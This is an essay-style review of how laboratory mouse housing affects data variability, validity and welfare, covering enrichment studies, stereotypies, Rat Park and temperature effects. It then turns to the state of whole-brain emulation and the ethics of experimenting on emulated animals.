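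The overall result also needs some care, because failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that two things are equal. Suppose a researcher measures 24 mice in each kind of housing, the number per strain at each level in the experiment by Bailoo and colleagues, and the two standard deviations are identical. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true ratio of the standard deviations still runs from about 0.66 to 1.5. At a ratio of 1.5, the more variable group would need more than twice as many mice for the same precision, and a finding of "no significant difference" in such an experiment can't rule this out. The 432 mice in the 2004 study would narrow the interval to between about 0.87 and 1.15. Getting it within 10 per cent would take more than 400 mice in each kind of housing.

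To show that two kinds of housing are equally good for data, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would be tolerable, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Kentner and colleagues instead reported that their comparisons did not reach significance, which does not show that the two kinds of housing are equally good.

Cait and colleagues come closer to showing equal variability. They found an average difference in the logarithm of the coefficient of variation of 0.03, with a z-score of 0.93. These figures imply that the average coefficients in the two kinds of housing probably differ by no more than about 10 per cent. A 10 per cent difference would mean increasing groups of 16 animals to about 20, but the best estimate of the difference is much smaller.

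However, this is an average over many diseases and measures, and a laboratory usually cares about one or two. If enrichment makes some measures more variable and others less, as in the data from André and colleagues, the average effect can be close to zero even when the measure a particular laboratory uses becomes more variable. A laboratory that depends on a single test should check how enrichment affects the variability of that test.

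The coefficient of variation can also mislead, because it divides by the mean. Suppose undrugged mice from barren cages spend 40 seconds on the open arms of the plus-maze, with a standard deviation of 10, and calmer mice from enriched cages spend 50 seconds, with a standard deviation of 12.5. Both coefficients are 0.25, but to detect a drug effect of 10 seconds, the researcher needs 16 mice per group from barren cages and 25 from enriched ones. The group sizes would be equal only if the drug effect grew with the mean, to 12.5 seconds in enriched mice. The variance shares from the 2004 experiment largely avoid this problem, because they divide the variance among similar mice by the total variance, which includes the strain differences the researchers wanted to detect.

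A large, general increase in variability from enrichment is therefore unlikely, and the best-designed experiment found no such increase in females. This removes the main scientific argument for keeping cages empty, but it does not show that data from barren cages are sound. Török and Bárdos (2026), in *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice*, argue that poor housing mostly shifts results in a consistent direction, for instance by making the animals more anxious, and that researchers who look only for random noise will miss this. If poor housing affected all the mice in a colony similarly, their results could still vary little. The review gives a reason to look for such shifts but reports no effect sizes.

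### Fighting among male mice

The 2004 experiment and the one by Bailoo and colleagues both used only females, so the best evidence leaves out males. Bailoo and colleagues explain that some forms of enrichment lead to escalating aggression in males. Of the studies that Cait and colleagues pooled, 63 per cent used only males, but none of the studies that grouped male mice reported whether the added resources had caused fights.

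Experiments have found that enrichment can either increase or reduce aggression and stress in male mice. A shelter may give a chased mouse somewhere to hide, but it may also give a dominant male something to guard. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues cite reports that enriched male mice fought more, seemed more anxious and had higher stress hormone levels. They also describe an experiment in which CD-1 males spent six weeks in a large cage with wheels, shelters and nests. After a stressful social encounter, these males had about half the stress hormone levels of control males. *Effects of temporary access to environmental enrichment*, which calls aggression one of the most serious welfare problems for male laboratory mice, cites studies in which mice fought more in conventional cages than in complex ones.

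The timing of enrichment may explain some of the conflict. Kentner and colleagues note that CD-1 mice can become territorial when somebody adds new objects to an established cage, which upsets the existing hierarchy. Some experiments in which mice and rats had a stimulating environment throughout their lives produced no reports of fighting in either sex. This fits the idea that males fight more over new objects than over those they grew up with, but the experiments also differed in strain and cage design.

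The Swiss comparison of pet and laboratory cages included males and recorded aggression. The odds of seeing aggression were 1.19 times as high in the pet cages, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.32 to 4.48, so pet cages might cut the odds by about two-thirds or more than quadruple them. Gygax and colleagues saw few fights in either kind of cage, and a study of 16 cages was unlikely to show whether cage type affects aggression.

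Fighting could also affect the data, because two males from one cage may differ more than two from separate cages if one loses every fight and cannot leave. Török and Bárdos suggest that social stress increases variation within groups and shifts their averages. If enrichment provokes fights in a particular strain, it might raise variability in that strain even though it does not do so in general.

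Laboratories often avoid the problem by housing males alone, but according to *To Group or Not to Group*, a review of housing for male mice, solitary males had faster heart rates and more broken rest than males paired with a sterilized female. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for welfare. One earlier review concluded that the effects were too small to be important and that better cages might offset them. Török and Bárdos are more critical of isolation and recommend keeping compatible males in stable groups of two to five. They also advise moving some of the used nesting material into each clean cage to preserve the scent marks that cleaning would remove.

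## Whether animals from barren cages are abnormal subjects

Animals from barren cages can give consistent data and still be abnormal. Würbel (2001), in *Ideal homes?*, reviews three ways barren housing interferes with the brain and behaviour. It deprives young animals of stimulation, leaves them following rules of behaviour that would work in the wild but fail in a cage, and disrupts the processes by which animals adapt to their habitat. Würbel concludes that standard housing could make rodents less useful for research, especially in behavioural neuroscience.

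In *Stereotypies and other abnormal repetitive behaviors*, Garner (2005) reasons that animals use behaviour to regulate their bodies. A cold mouse, for example, builds a nest. If the cage prevents this, the resulting stress may alter the animal's physiology, and Garner treats abnormal behaviour as a sign that this may have happened. Abnormal animals could make an experiment less valid and its data more variable. They could also make its results harder to repeat, since laboratories would have different numbers of them. The pooled comparisons of barren and enriched cages found no general difference in variability, so the argument depends mostly on validity.

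### From a blocked escape to an altered brain

In *Effect of Cage-Induced Stereotypies on Measures of Affective State and Recurrent Perseveration*, Novak, Bailoo and colleagues (2016) cite suggestions that jumping and bar-gnawing in mice develop from attempts to escape. The mouse keeps trying without success, and the movement becomes fixed.

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to select one action and suppress others. One pathway through them promotes actions, another restrains them, and dopamine affects the balance between the two. If the restraining pathway is too weak, an action that should stop may keep recurring. Würbel told a conference in 2002 that recent evidence showed stereotypies to be a symptom of "cage-induced basal ganglia dysfunction". Garner (2002), in *Why every scientist should care about animal welfare*, compares them with the stereotypies of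 people with autism or schizophrenia. Stanford Medicine's *Stereotypies*, part of a guide to mouse behaviour, attributes them to "an abnormal animal in an abnormal environment".

The last step in the argument is that such a mouse poorly represents a healthy one. Most behavioural tests require an animal to start, stop or change what it is doing. If the cage has impaired the circuits that control this, a researcher may mistake a drug's effect on the impairment for an effect on memory.

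A mouse can perform stereotypies without having a damaged brain, though. *Assessing the Validity of Abnormal Repetitive Behaviours* (Mason and Kitchenham, 2025) describes two ways these behaviours develop, which can operate together. In the first, a frustrated animal repeats a response that is normal for its species until it becomes routine. Such an animal is unhappy, but its brain may be working as it should. In the second, poor conditions change the circuits that regulate behaviour.

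Latham and Mason (2010), in *Frustration and perseveration in stereotypic captive animals*, tried to separate frustration from loss of behavioural control as causes of stereotypy. They raised CD-1 mice, an outbred strain, in enriched or standard cages and moved them all to standard cages at three months. The mice that had lost their enrichment became far more stereotypic than those that had never had any, and worked harder to reach enrichment. But they were no more prone to repeat useless responses in a learning test, which suggests that frustration had increased their stereotypies without any further loss of behavioural control. Gross, Richter and Engel (2012), in *Cage-induced stereotypies, perseveration and the effects of environmental enrichment in laboratory mice*, removed enrichment from the same strain at 6 or 11 months and found no increase in stereotypies. The difference in age may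 explain the conflicting results, but neither experiment tested that.

### Tests of perseveration

Recurrent perseveration is the inappropriate repetition of a response. If stereotypies come from weak inhibition of action, a mouse that does a lot of backflips should also show recurrent perseveration in unrelated tests.

Novak's team ran the two-choice guessing task with hungry mice. In each of its 80 trials, a mouse left a start box and entered one of two compartments, only one of which held a chocolate pellet it could reach. A computer program made this pellet less likely to be on the side the mouse had recently chosen more often. If the mouse had gone left in 15 of the last 20 trials, for example, the pellet had a 25 per cent chance of being on the left. A mouse therefore does best by choosing each side equally often, in any order.

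The perseveration score measures how well a mouse's last three choices predict its next one. Novak's team also counted runs of four identical choices. A mouse choosing at random would produce about ten such runs, counting overlapping ones. Other researchers use extinction, in which they stop rewarding a learned response and see how long the animal keeps making it.

Early results supported the theory. In *Evidence for a relationship between cage stereotypies and behavioural disinhibition*, Garner and Mason (2002) found that stereotypies in bank voles correlated with signs of poor behavioural control. According to innovations-report's *Stuck in a rut*, voles that gnawed their cages a lot were more active, switched more often between kinds of behaviour and persisted abnormally. Researchers have since reported similar correlations in parrots, bears, horses and C57BL/6 mice.

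Studies of CD-1 mice have repeatedly failed to find a link between stereotypy and perseveration. Gross, Engel and colleagues (2011), in *Cage-induced stereotypies in female ICR CD-1 mice*, raised 40 females in barren or enriched cages until 6 or 16 weeks of age. Enrichment reduced stereotypy, but mice with more stereotypy did not perseverate more on a guessing task. The team included Garner and Würbel, so hostility to the idea cannot explain the result. They concluded that either the task had not measured perseveration or these stereotypies did not come from poor inhibition. Gross and colleagues (2012) used an extinction test on 48 mice and again found no evidence of a causal link. Bailoo and colleagues also had a null result on perseveration.

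Novak and colleagues tested 44 CD-1 mice and 40 C57BL/6 mice, all females from cages without nesting material. Stereotypy did not predict the perseveration score in either strain. But the C57BL/6 mice that most often retraced the same path along the cage lid made more runs of identical choices, and mice with more of these runs found fewer pellets. This gives the theory some support, though runs were a secondary measure. Novak's team checked five measures in each strain against the level of stereotypy. If the ten tests were independent, chance would produce at least one result as strong as the one for overall stereotypy about 8 per cent of the time.

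With 44 mice, a true correlation of 0.4 would reach significance a little less than 80 per cent of the time, and a correlation of 0.2 only about a quarter of the time. Strong correlations in CD-1 mice now look unlikely, but experiments of this size could have missed weak ones.

Correlations between individuals are also only indirect evidence of a cage's effects. If barren cages weakened inhibition equally in every mouse, and temperament determined which mice did backflips, stereotypy would not predict perseveration within the colony, even though every mouse was impaired. Mason and Kitchenham advise against using abnormal repetitive behaviour to compare the welfare of individuals or strains, because differences in activity, flexibility and reaction to stress confound the comparison. It is better to compare animals from barren and enriched cages directly. Novak's team cite three studies in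 which barren-reared animals were more perseverative and two in which they were not. In the 2011 experiment, enriched mice made fewer repetitions, but the team found no clear effect on perseveration as a whole.

The middle step of the argument is therefore weak for laboratory mice, at least if it claims that a mouse gnawing its bars has faulty basal ganglia. Garner was more careful in 2005 than some later summaries. He considered it unsettled whether the brain differences in stereotypic animals are abnormal at all, which common tests they affect, and whether enrichment improves behavioural data.

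*An Exploration Based Cognitive Bias Test for Mice* reports that highly stereotypic mice moved faster and visited more arms of a maze during training than other mice, but were just as good at telling rewarded arms from unpleasant ones. This is partial evidence that stereotypy is a bigger problem for studies that measure activity than for those that measure simple learning.

Stereotypy is better evidence about welfare than about brain damage. Mason and Kitchenham conclude that when housing makes animals prone to repetitive behaviour, we can reliably infer that it also causes negative moods. Not all miserable animals develop such behaviour, though, because some just become inactive. Evidence from individual mice is patchier. Novak's team trained mice in a maze where some arms led to food and darkness and others to bright light and noise, then opened the arms in between. Among the CD-1 mice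 that did backflips, the more a mouse did, the more it avoided the new arms. The team read this as pessimism, but only nine mice did backflips, and they may have preferred arms they knew.

### Experiments in which housing changed the conclusion

The argument from validity holds if mice from ordinary cages lead researchers to wrong conclusions for any reason, whether or not the basal ganglia are involved. In several experiments, results changed when researchers changed the mice's living conditions.

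Zipple, Loflin and Kuo (2025) used the elevated plus-maze in *Transfer to a naturalistic setting restructures fear responses in laboratory mice*. A caged mouse usually explores the open arms on its first visit and avoids them afterwards. ScienceAlert reports that SSRIs, a common class of anxiety drugs, do not remove this learned fear.

According to Defector's *What A Week Of Freedom Can Do For A Lab Mouse*, the team put dozens of laboratory mice through the maze repeatedly, and their avoidance grew. Half then spent a week in an outdoor enclosure about 10,000 times the size of a cage, where they dug burrows, found food and mixed with other mice, while the rest stayed in their cages. ScienceAlert reports that 44 mice were released.

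After the week outdoors, the released mice were only as fearful as they had been on their first visit. Live Science's *Lab mice that 'touch grass' are less anxious* reports that they spent twice as long on the open arms as mice that had stayed caged. Forgetting cannot explain the difference, because the caged mice went through the same tests and the same wait. Mice that already lived outdoors did not develop the fear.

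The result complicates the use of this response as a model of anxiety, because a company might look for a drug to remove a fear that a week in the field also removes. But the field differed from the cage in soil, weather, social contact, exercise and space, and Zipple says the experiment cannot separate the effect of a return to nature from that of a more complex and unpredictable life. He guesses that control over their surroundings made the difference. Exposure to daylight may also explain the result, since the team ran the maze under bright light, which mice may mind less after a week outdoors.

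The experiment also does not show that a better cage would be enough. In a separate experiment by Bailoo's team, cage enrichment had no detectable effect on the time mice spent in the maze's open arms, though those mice had not already learned to fear the maze.

Housing can also change what a geneticist concludes. In the experiment by Rampon and colleagues in which enrichment overcame memory deficits, the mice lacked part of the NMDA receptor in one region of the hippocampus. This receptor helps to strengthen connections between brain cells. Without enrichment, the mice were bad at recognizing objects, telling smells apart and remembering where they had been frightened. Researchers with only barren cages would have concluded that these memories require the receptor in that region. The fuller conclusion is that mice with little experience need it there, but mice with more experience can form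 these memories another way. In 2002, Würbel mentioned other gene deletions that had altered behaviour in mice from standard housing but not in mice from enriched housing or mice that people had handled when young.

The best-understood cases involve temperature. Kokolus and colleagues (2013) found that tumours grew more slowly in mice kept at about 30°C, where mice are comfortable, than in mice kept at the usual 22°C or so. Hylander, Repasky and Sexton (2022), in *Using Mice to Model Human Disease*, review later work from the same laboratory. Mice kept at the cooler temperature burn energy to stay warm and release more noradrenaline, a stress hormone that acts on immune cells and tumour cells. Their tumours respond less well to chemotherapy, radiation and immunotherapy. Drugs that block noradrenaline receptors reduce the difference between cool and warm mice, which is strong evidence for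 the mechanism.

Cold housing can completely hide the effect of a gene. Hylander and colleagues describe mice that lacked a protein used to generate body heat. Researchers expected these mice to become obese, but the mice did so only when kept at a comfortable temperature instead of the colder standard temperature.

The laboratory put a chemical hand-warmer under part of the cage floor so that mice could escape the cold, and these mice controlled their tumours about as well as mice in warm rooms.

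In all these cases the treatment effect also depends on conditions, so they support the argument against uniformity equally well. They are evidence of abnormality only if there is a reason to prefer one result to the other. There is a decent reason in the case of temperature, since people in clothes and heated rooms are seldom cold all day, but no obvious one for the deleted receptor, because both results are correct and they are most informative together.

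### Rat Park

Rat Park is the most famous experiment of this kind, but its results are among the least secure. In the late 1970s Bruce Alexander and colleagues at Simon Fraser University, in Canada, suspected that laboratory rats took morphine because they lived alone in small metal cages. They built a colony with 200 times the floor area of a standard cage and put 16 to 20 rats of both sexes in it, with food, wheels and balls. Rats in both the colony and the cages could drink either tap water or a sweetened morphine solution. In one condition, caged males drank 19 times as much morphine as males in the colony.

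The experiment is too weak to support journalists' later claim that loneliness causes addiction. The groups were small, some rats died, equipment failed, and the researchers measured drinking differently in the colony and in the cages. The colony rats also had more company, space and exercise than the caged rats, so the experiment could not show which of these mattered.

Bruce Petrie, one of Alexander's graduate students, tried to repeat the result in 1996 with 20 rats and could not. His caged and colony rats both drank less morphine than Alexander's had, and he suggested that the two studies had used genetically different rats. Bozarth and colleagues (1989) had found that isolation can affect how much heroin rats take, but that rats need not be isolated to find heroin or cocaine rewarding.

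The broader idea has held up better than the experiment. In later studies, enriched mice were less likely to resume seeking cocaine when they met a cue associated with it, although a dose of cocaine still made them resume. In a 2020 review, Shaun Khoo describes this as conceptual replication without direct replication. The evidence supports the claim that housing affects how rodents take drugs, but the 19-fold difference should not be used as an estimate.

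### Abnormal compared with what

Sherwin asked in 2004 whether animals from barren cages are "abnormal" and so unfit to serve as a baseline. Sherwin also suggested that such animals, when used as controls, may be more accurately described as a treatment group. This is a good way to see the problem, but it leaves open which animals would make proper controls.

Wild mice, the obvious standard for normality, carry parasites, go hungry and often die young, and reproducing their lives in a laboratory would be unkind and not very useful. Living wild also shifts different traits in different directions. Wild-caught African striped mice perseverate less than captive-bred ones, which fits the idea that captivity harms behavioural control, but they are also more fearful and less active. By their standard, captive striped mice are abnormally bold. Zipple's mice became less fearful in the field, but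 the striped mice show that more natural conditions don't reliably make animals calmer.

If healthy people are the standard, researchers have to decide which people. Hylander's team cite an argument by Martin and colleagues that ordinary control mice are overweight and unstimulated, because they have unlimited food and almost nothing to do. Such mice have more inflammation and get tumours sooner. A treatment that seems to cure their disease might only be correcting the effects of how they are kept, and would then work less well in fitter patients. But many patients are also overweight and sedentary, so these mice may be the better model for testing a diabetes drug. A researcher should choose them for that reason, not because barren cages are standard.

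For some questions, the animal should resemble a person who is already ill or deprived. A study of isolation, for example, needs isolated animals. But if a researcher stresses half the mice to model depression, and the other half are already cold and frustrated, the experiment compares more stress with less. It will tend to underestimate the effect of stress, and may miss it entirely if the controls already score nearly as badly as a mouse can.

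So nobody can call a barren-housed mouse a normal or abnormal subject without saying what it is supposed to represent. This also weakens the defence that barren housing is neutral, because an empty cage at 22°C is a particular set of conditions, and it is hard to name a human population whose living conditions resemble it. People who use barren cages should probably bear the burden of proof, at least in research on stress, anxiety, immunity and cancer, where the evidence that housing matters is strongest. Cait and colleagues' findings on disease also support this view.

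When the right standard is unclear, a researcher can test the treatment under two kinds of housing, as Martin and colleagues recommend. If a drug works in both, the choice of standard matters less. But detecting a 10-second difference between the drug's effects in the two kinds of housing takes about four times as many mice as detecting an average effect of 10 seconds.

### Whether better-housed animals predict human results better

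Hylander's team say that reducing stress in mice "should" make discoveries easier to carry over to patients. Zipple told Defector that fewer than 10 per cent of drugs that succeed in laboratory animals win approval for people, and that he thinks the laboratory environment explains much of the gap. He may be partly right, but drugs also fail for reasons that enriched housing will not fix, such as differences between mice and people, small or badly controlled animal experiments, and companies running out of money.

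The most direct evidence comes from changing the microbes that mice carry. Rosshart and colleagues (2019) tested two treatments that had looked promising in ordinary laboratory mice but failed in people. They gave both to laboratory-strain mice that had acquired wild microbes from wild surrogate mothers.

One of these was the antibody TGN1412, which in 2006, according to Live Science, caused nearly fatal immune reactions in the first six healthy volunteers to receive it. In ordinary laboratory mice the drug had activated cells that calm the immune system, but in the mice with wild microbes it set off an inflammatory response, as it had in the volunteers. The other treatment blocked an inflammatory signal during septic shock. It saved ordinary laboratory mice but not the mice with wild microbes, which again matched the human result.

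This evidence is impressive, but it concerns microbes, not cage furniture. A mouse with a nest, a shelter and a wheel can still have the immune system of an animal exposed to very few germs. The evidence also doesn't directly support the welfare argument, since some wild microbes make mice ill.

The team also chose two treatments that were already known to have failed. If fewer than 10 per cent of drugs that work in laboratory animals win approval, a test that rejected every such drug would be right more than 90 per cent of the time but useless, because it would reject the drugs that help patients. Two failed treatments can't show whether a test would pass those drugs.

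Zipple proposes following the usual experiments with a stage of testing in animals that live outside laboratory conditions. Suppose that 100 drugs pass the usual experiments and 8 of them would help patients. If the extra stage rejected half of the 92 ineffective drugs and one of the 8 useful ones, 53 drugs would go forward and 7 would work. The success rate would rise from 8 to 13 per cent, and companies would run 47 fewer human trial programmes but lose one useful drug. Whether the extra stage was worthwhile would depend on how useful that drug was.

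Directly measuring whether better housing improves prediction would require testing many drugs whose effects in people are already known, including a fair number that worked, in both barren-housed and better-housed animals. The people running the tests should not know which drugs had succeeded. Suppose results from the better-housed animals matched the effects in people for 70 per cent of the drugs, results from the barren-housed animals matched for 50 per cent, and the two sets of results disagreed for 40 per cent. Detecting that advantage reliably would take about 75 drugs, each with its own pair of animal experiments. Neither the week in the field nor the work on temperature makes this comparison, and the experiment with wild microbes covers only two drugs.

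## Emulated brains as research subjects: what exists and what has been argued

Nobody has yet built a whole-brain emulation of any animal. In 2026, companies and hobbyists showed models of fly brains walking, flying and playing video games, and some people said that the flies had been "uploaded". Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious. The word "uploaded" blurs the differences between a map of a brain's wiring, a model that predicts how its neurons will fire, a simulated body that moves, and an emulation of a particular brain.

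Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that there was none.

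They also set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. It covers the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, how connections change with experience, and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits. A model that meets the standard may still be a poor copy of the brain.

### Maps of wiring

To map a brain, researchers preserve it after the animal's death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

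The leading example is a map of an adult male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts it at about 166,700 neurons. Because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, the map shows how signals travel from the brain towards the legs and wings. The work took ten years and 44 person-years of checking by hand, according to the Chinese news report *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* ("The fruit-fly *Matrix* is here!"; 新智元, 2026).

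Other animals are further behind. Apart from the fly map, the figures below are those Zanichelli and colleagues gave in 2025.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | All of it, in about ten datasets | About half |
| Fruit fly | Brain and nerve cord of one male; brain of one female | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
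| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million, about 1% |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

The main obstacle to a complete map of the mouse brain is money. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for the photography and $7–21 billion for checking the traced neurons. Better software has since cut the cost of checking to roughly that of photography, at least for pieces of about a cubic millimetre. If the same held for the whole brain, the total would be closer to half a billion dollars.

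As Mineault explains, even a perfect map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not the strength of each connection, the delay before a signal arrives, or how readily each neuron fires.

### Models that predict neural activity

The simplest way to fill these gaps is to guess. Mineault describes a model of the fly brain that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, loses some of the charge over time, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same threshold, delay and other properties. If A(ij) is the number of connections from neuron j to neuron i, counted as negative when they inhibit, the strength of the link is

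w(ij) = g × A(ij)

where g is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team found by trial and error.

This shortcut is crude, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that models using the fly's wiring have successfully predicted neural responses and the workings of circuits for feeding and grooming. Flies are a favourable case because their brains are much alike from one fly to the next, and the wiring largely determines what each circuit does. Learning matters more in the mammalian cortex, so a similar shortcut would probably do worse in a mouse.

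Researchers have built detailed models of pieces of mouse cortex, with computer-generated guesses about much of the wiring. The field mainly lacks data. By 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and recordings usually lasted minutes or hours. Many also required holding the animal's head still, so a model fitted to those recordings would partly describe an animal under restraint.

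Computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Four to seven of the largest chips of 2025 could hold that. Moving signals between chips quickly enough is harder. A human emulation is much further off, probably a few decades, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

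### Virtual bodies and their surroundings

A brain model with no body has nothing to see or move. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the field, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), therefore includes a way for the emulated brain to interact with an environment through a body. The body can be a robot in the real world or a virtual body in a simulated one.

The simulated body and environment have to convert light, sound and chemical signals such as hormones into neural activity, and neural activity into movement. They also help test the model. If a simulated fly falls over when a real one would walk, something in the model is wrong.

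A hobbyist project, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), shows the steps. A webcam serves as the eyes of a brain model with the male fly's wiring. Every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, software turns the camera's picture into signals for neurons that detect motion and approaching objects. The model then runs for 200 steps of a tenth of a millisecond each, and the activity of its motor neurons drives the legs of a small walking machine. Sensors on the machine measure its rotation and motor speeds and feed these readings to the neurons for balance and leg position. Two earlier projects that it builds on lack this sensor feedback, so their simulated flies cannot sense their own movement.

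The virtual surroundings built so far are very simple. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, presented a simulated fly in March 2026 that walks and grooms itself on a small white plane. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives the model's size as 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million connections. That neuron count matches the female brain map, which doesn't include the nerve cord, so something other than mapped wiring must turn the brain's commands into steps. In September a graduate student put a model of the male fly into the video game Minecraft, in an empty room with glass walls and a grey stone floor. One viewer of the video felt sorry for a fly that could not smell anything.

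BAAIWorm gives a simulated worm slightly more to do. *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)* (miscellaneousstuff, 2025) describes how it joins a model of the brain to one of the body and environment, with the aim of making the worm move towards food.

The white plane that Eon's fly occupies is barer than a shoe-box mouse cage, which has bedding. But the connections in the fly's emulated brain never change, so it cannot form memories, and barren surroundings cannot affect its development as they might affect a young mouse's. They could affect the development of an emulated mouse that was able to learn.

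Realistic movement is also weak evidence of a realistic brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a nematode worm's nervous system to the simulated body of a fly. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's senses, and an artificial neural network learned through trial and error to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Since a worm has no legs, the realistic walking must have come from the training and the body model.

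Mineault makes a similar complaint about the popular fly demonstrations. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, had trained heavily on one track and made little use of what it saw. A drug test on such a model would have serious problems with construct validity, however convincing the movements looked.

Sceptics of brain emulation often cite the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring scientists mapped about forty years ago. Yet *What it's like to be a worm* points out that OpenWorm, a project to emulate it, is still unfinished after 15 years, and attributes the difficulty partly to processes inside the cells, which a wiring map doesn't show. In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn goes further and argues from the worm that recreating human intelligence in a computer is almost certainly impossible.

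That seems too strong. OpenWorm's difficulties are good evidence that a wiring map is not enough, but in 2025 researchers could still record only about half of the worm's neurons at once. Attempts to simulate the worm may fail because the task is impossible, or because researchers haven't yet measured what they need. We can't tell which from the worm until somebody has those measurements.

### Sandberg's case for caution

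Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. BioEdge, a bioethics publication, quotes his rule that we should assume an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. If mice are ever emulated, this rule would require researchers to have as good a reason for hurting an emulated mouse as for hurting a real one.

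In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg uses his usual example of a pinched tail to argue that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse. This argument is partly about the person doing the pinching, and it would hold even if the emulation felt nothing. He also argues that if an emulated animal could suffer, we ought to avoid making it suffer. That argument requires only that suffering be possible, so a researcher who thinks emulations probably feel nothing can still accept it.

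The possibility that emulated mice can suffer matters more because programs are easy to copy. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they can, and runs a painful experiment on 1,000 of them. If the suffering of copies adds up like that of separate animals, the expected harm equals that of the same experiment on 100 living mice.

Sandberg has also warned that modellers have a motive to dismiss the question. Saying that a simulation is only a simulation saves work and avoids arguments, and people who have said so for years will find it painful to change their minds.

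Sandberg wants research on emulations to follow something like existing animal-research ethics. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of one of his talks, suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for an emulation. Present law would do little to protect emulations. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the British system, which requires a licence and an assessment of harms and benefits for every project on living vertebrates or cephalopods. An emulated mouse is not a living vertebrate, so the wording would have to change to include it.

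Other animals will probably be emulated before mice. Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* reports that Sandberg expects snails and flies to come first. An article carried by MacSurfer predicts little concern about emulated worms or insects, because laboratories face few restrictions on research with living ones. If researchers apply the rules for the original animal to its emulation, they will get their early practice on subjects with almost no protection.

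The analogy also works best for a finished, accurate emulation. Carboncopies, a group that works on whole-brain emulation, questions whether it is ethical to discard imperfect versions while choosing between models. Researchers would probably make many faulty emulations of a mouse before they made a good one. A faulty emulation might be in a state that no living mouse is ever in, which would leave researchers no original animal to compare it with. BioEdge raises the related puzzle of whether deleting one of several identical copies kills anything.

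The philosopher Jonathan Birch has a principle that may suit the doubtful cases better. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* explains that something is a "sentience candidate" if there is evidence of a realistic possibility that it can feel, and the evidence is too strong to ignore responsibly. People who might make a candidate suffer have a duty to consider what precautions are proportionate. An accurate emulation of a mouse would probably qualify, and Sandberg's rule would protect it too. For a partial model, Birch's principle at least identifies what to look for, whereas Sandberg's rule doesn't specify how much of an animal must be emulated before it applies.

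### Painkillers and boredom

Sandberg has suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, or leaving out the brain systems that produce pain. According to the MacSurfer article, virtual painkillers could be better than real ones. This is plausible because a real drug spreads through the body and has side effects, while a modeller who knew which neurons are involved in pain could in principle silence only those.

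An emulated mouse that feels no pain would also be a different experimental subject. It might work well for studying vision, but it would be a bad choice for studying injury, and perhaps fear.

A Gizmodo report on a talk by Sandberg mentions the concern that a virtual environment might be too boring for its occupant. The obvious remedy is a better environment, since a painkiller would not relieve boredom. Another Gizmodo article, written with Sandberg's help, says that an uploaded mind would need a virtual body with all the critical functions of a real one, and that it is hard to know which functions are critical.

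Neither remark applies Würbel's argument to emulations. Sandberg's concern about boredom is about welfare, and it would take a separate argument to show that a dull or uniform virtual environment also makes research on emulations misleading.

### Whether a simulation could feel anything

Many people doubt that any of these precautions are necessary. They argue that a simulated fire doesn't burn anything, so there is no reason to think that a simulated brain feels anything. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* makes a more careful distinction. A simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, while a duplicate has the same relevant measurable properties and the same causal processes. In an ordinary computer, for example, a model neuron's voltage is a number in memory, not a voltage across a membrane. Hardware with physical artificial neurons might come closer to being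 a duplicate.

Carboncopies replies to the fire example that acid can burn things without being fire, so a substitute needs only the property that does the burning. If consciousness is a pattern of electrical spikes, transistors could produce the same pattern and so the same consciousness.

The reply depends heavily on its "if" clause. Someone who thinks experience comes from how a brain's activity is organized will accept it, but someone who thinks it comes from living tissue will not. Functionalists, who roughly take the first view, disagree about how much of the organization has to match. Some care only about inputs and outputs, which makes the worm-driven fly an awkward case for them, at least if walking is the output in question. Others require the internal workings to match as well, which no current fly model comes close to achieving.

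It is hard to see what experiment could show whether an emulated mouse feels anything. An accurate emulation would squeal when someone pinched its tail, whether or not it felt pain, because it would reproduce whatever causes a mouse to squeal. This is why Sandberg's rule applies even while the question is unsettled.

### Sparing living animals

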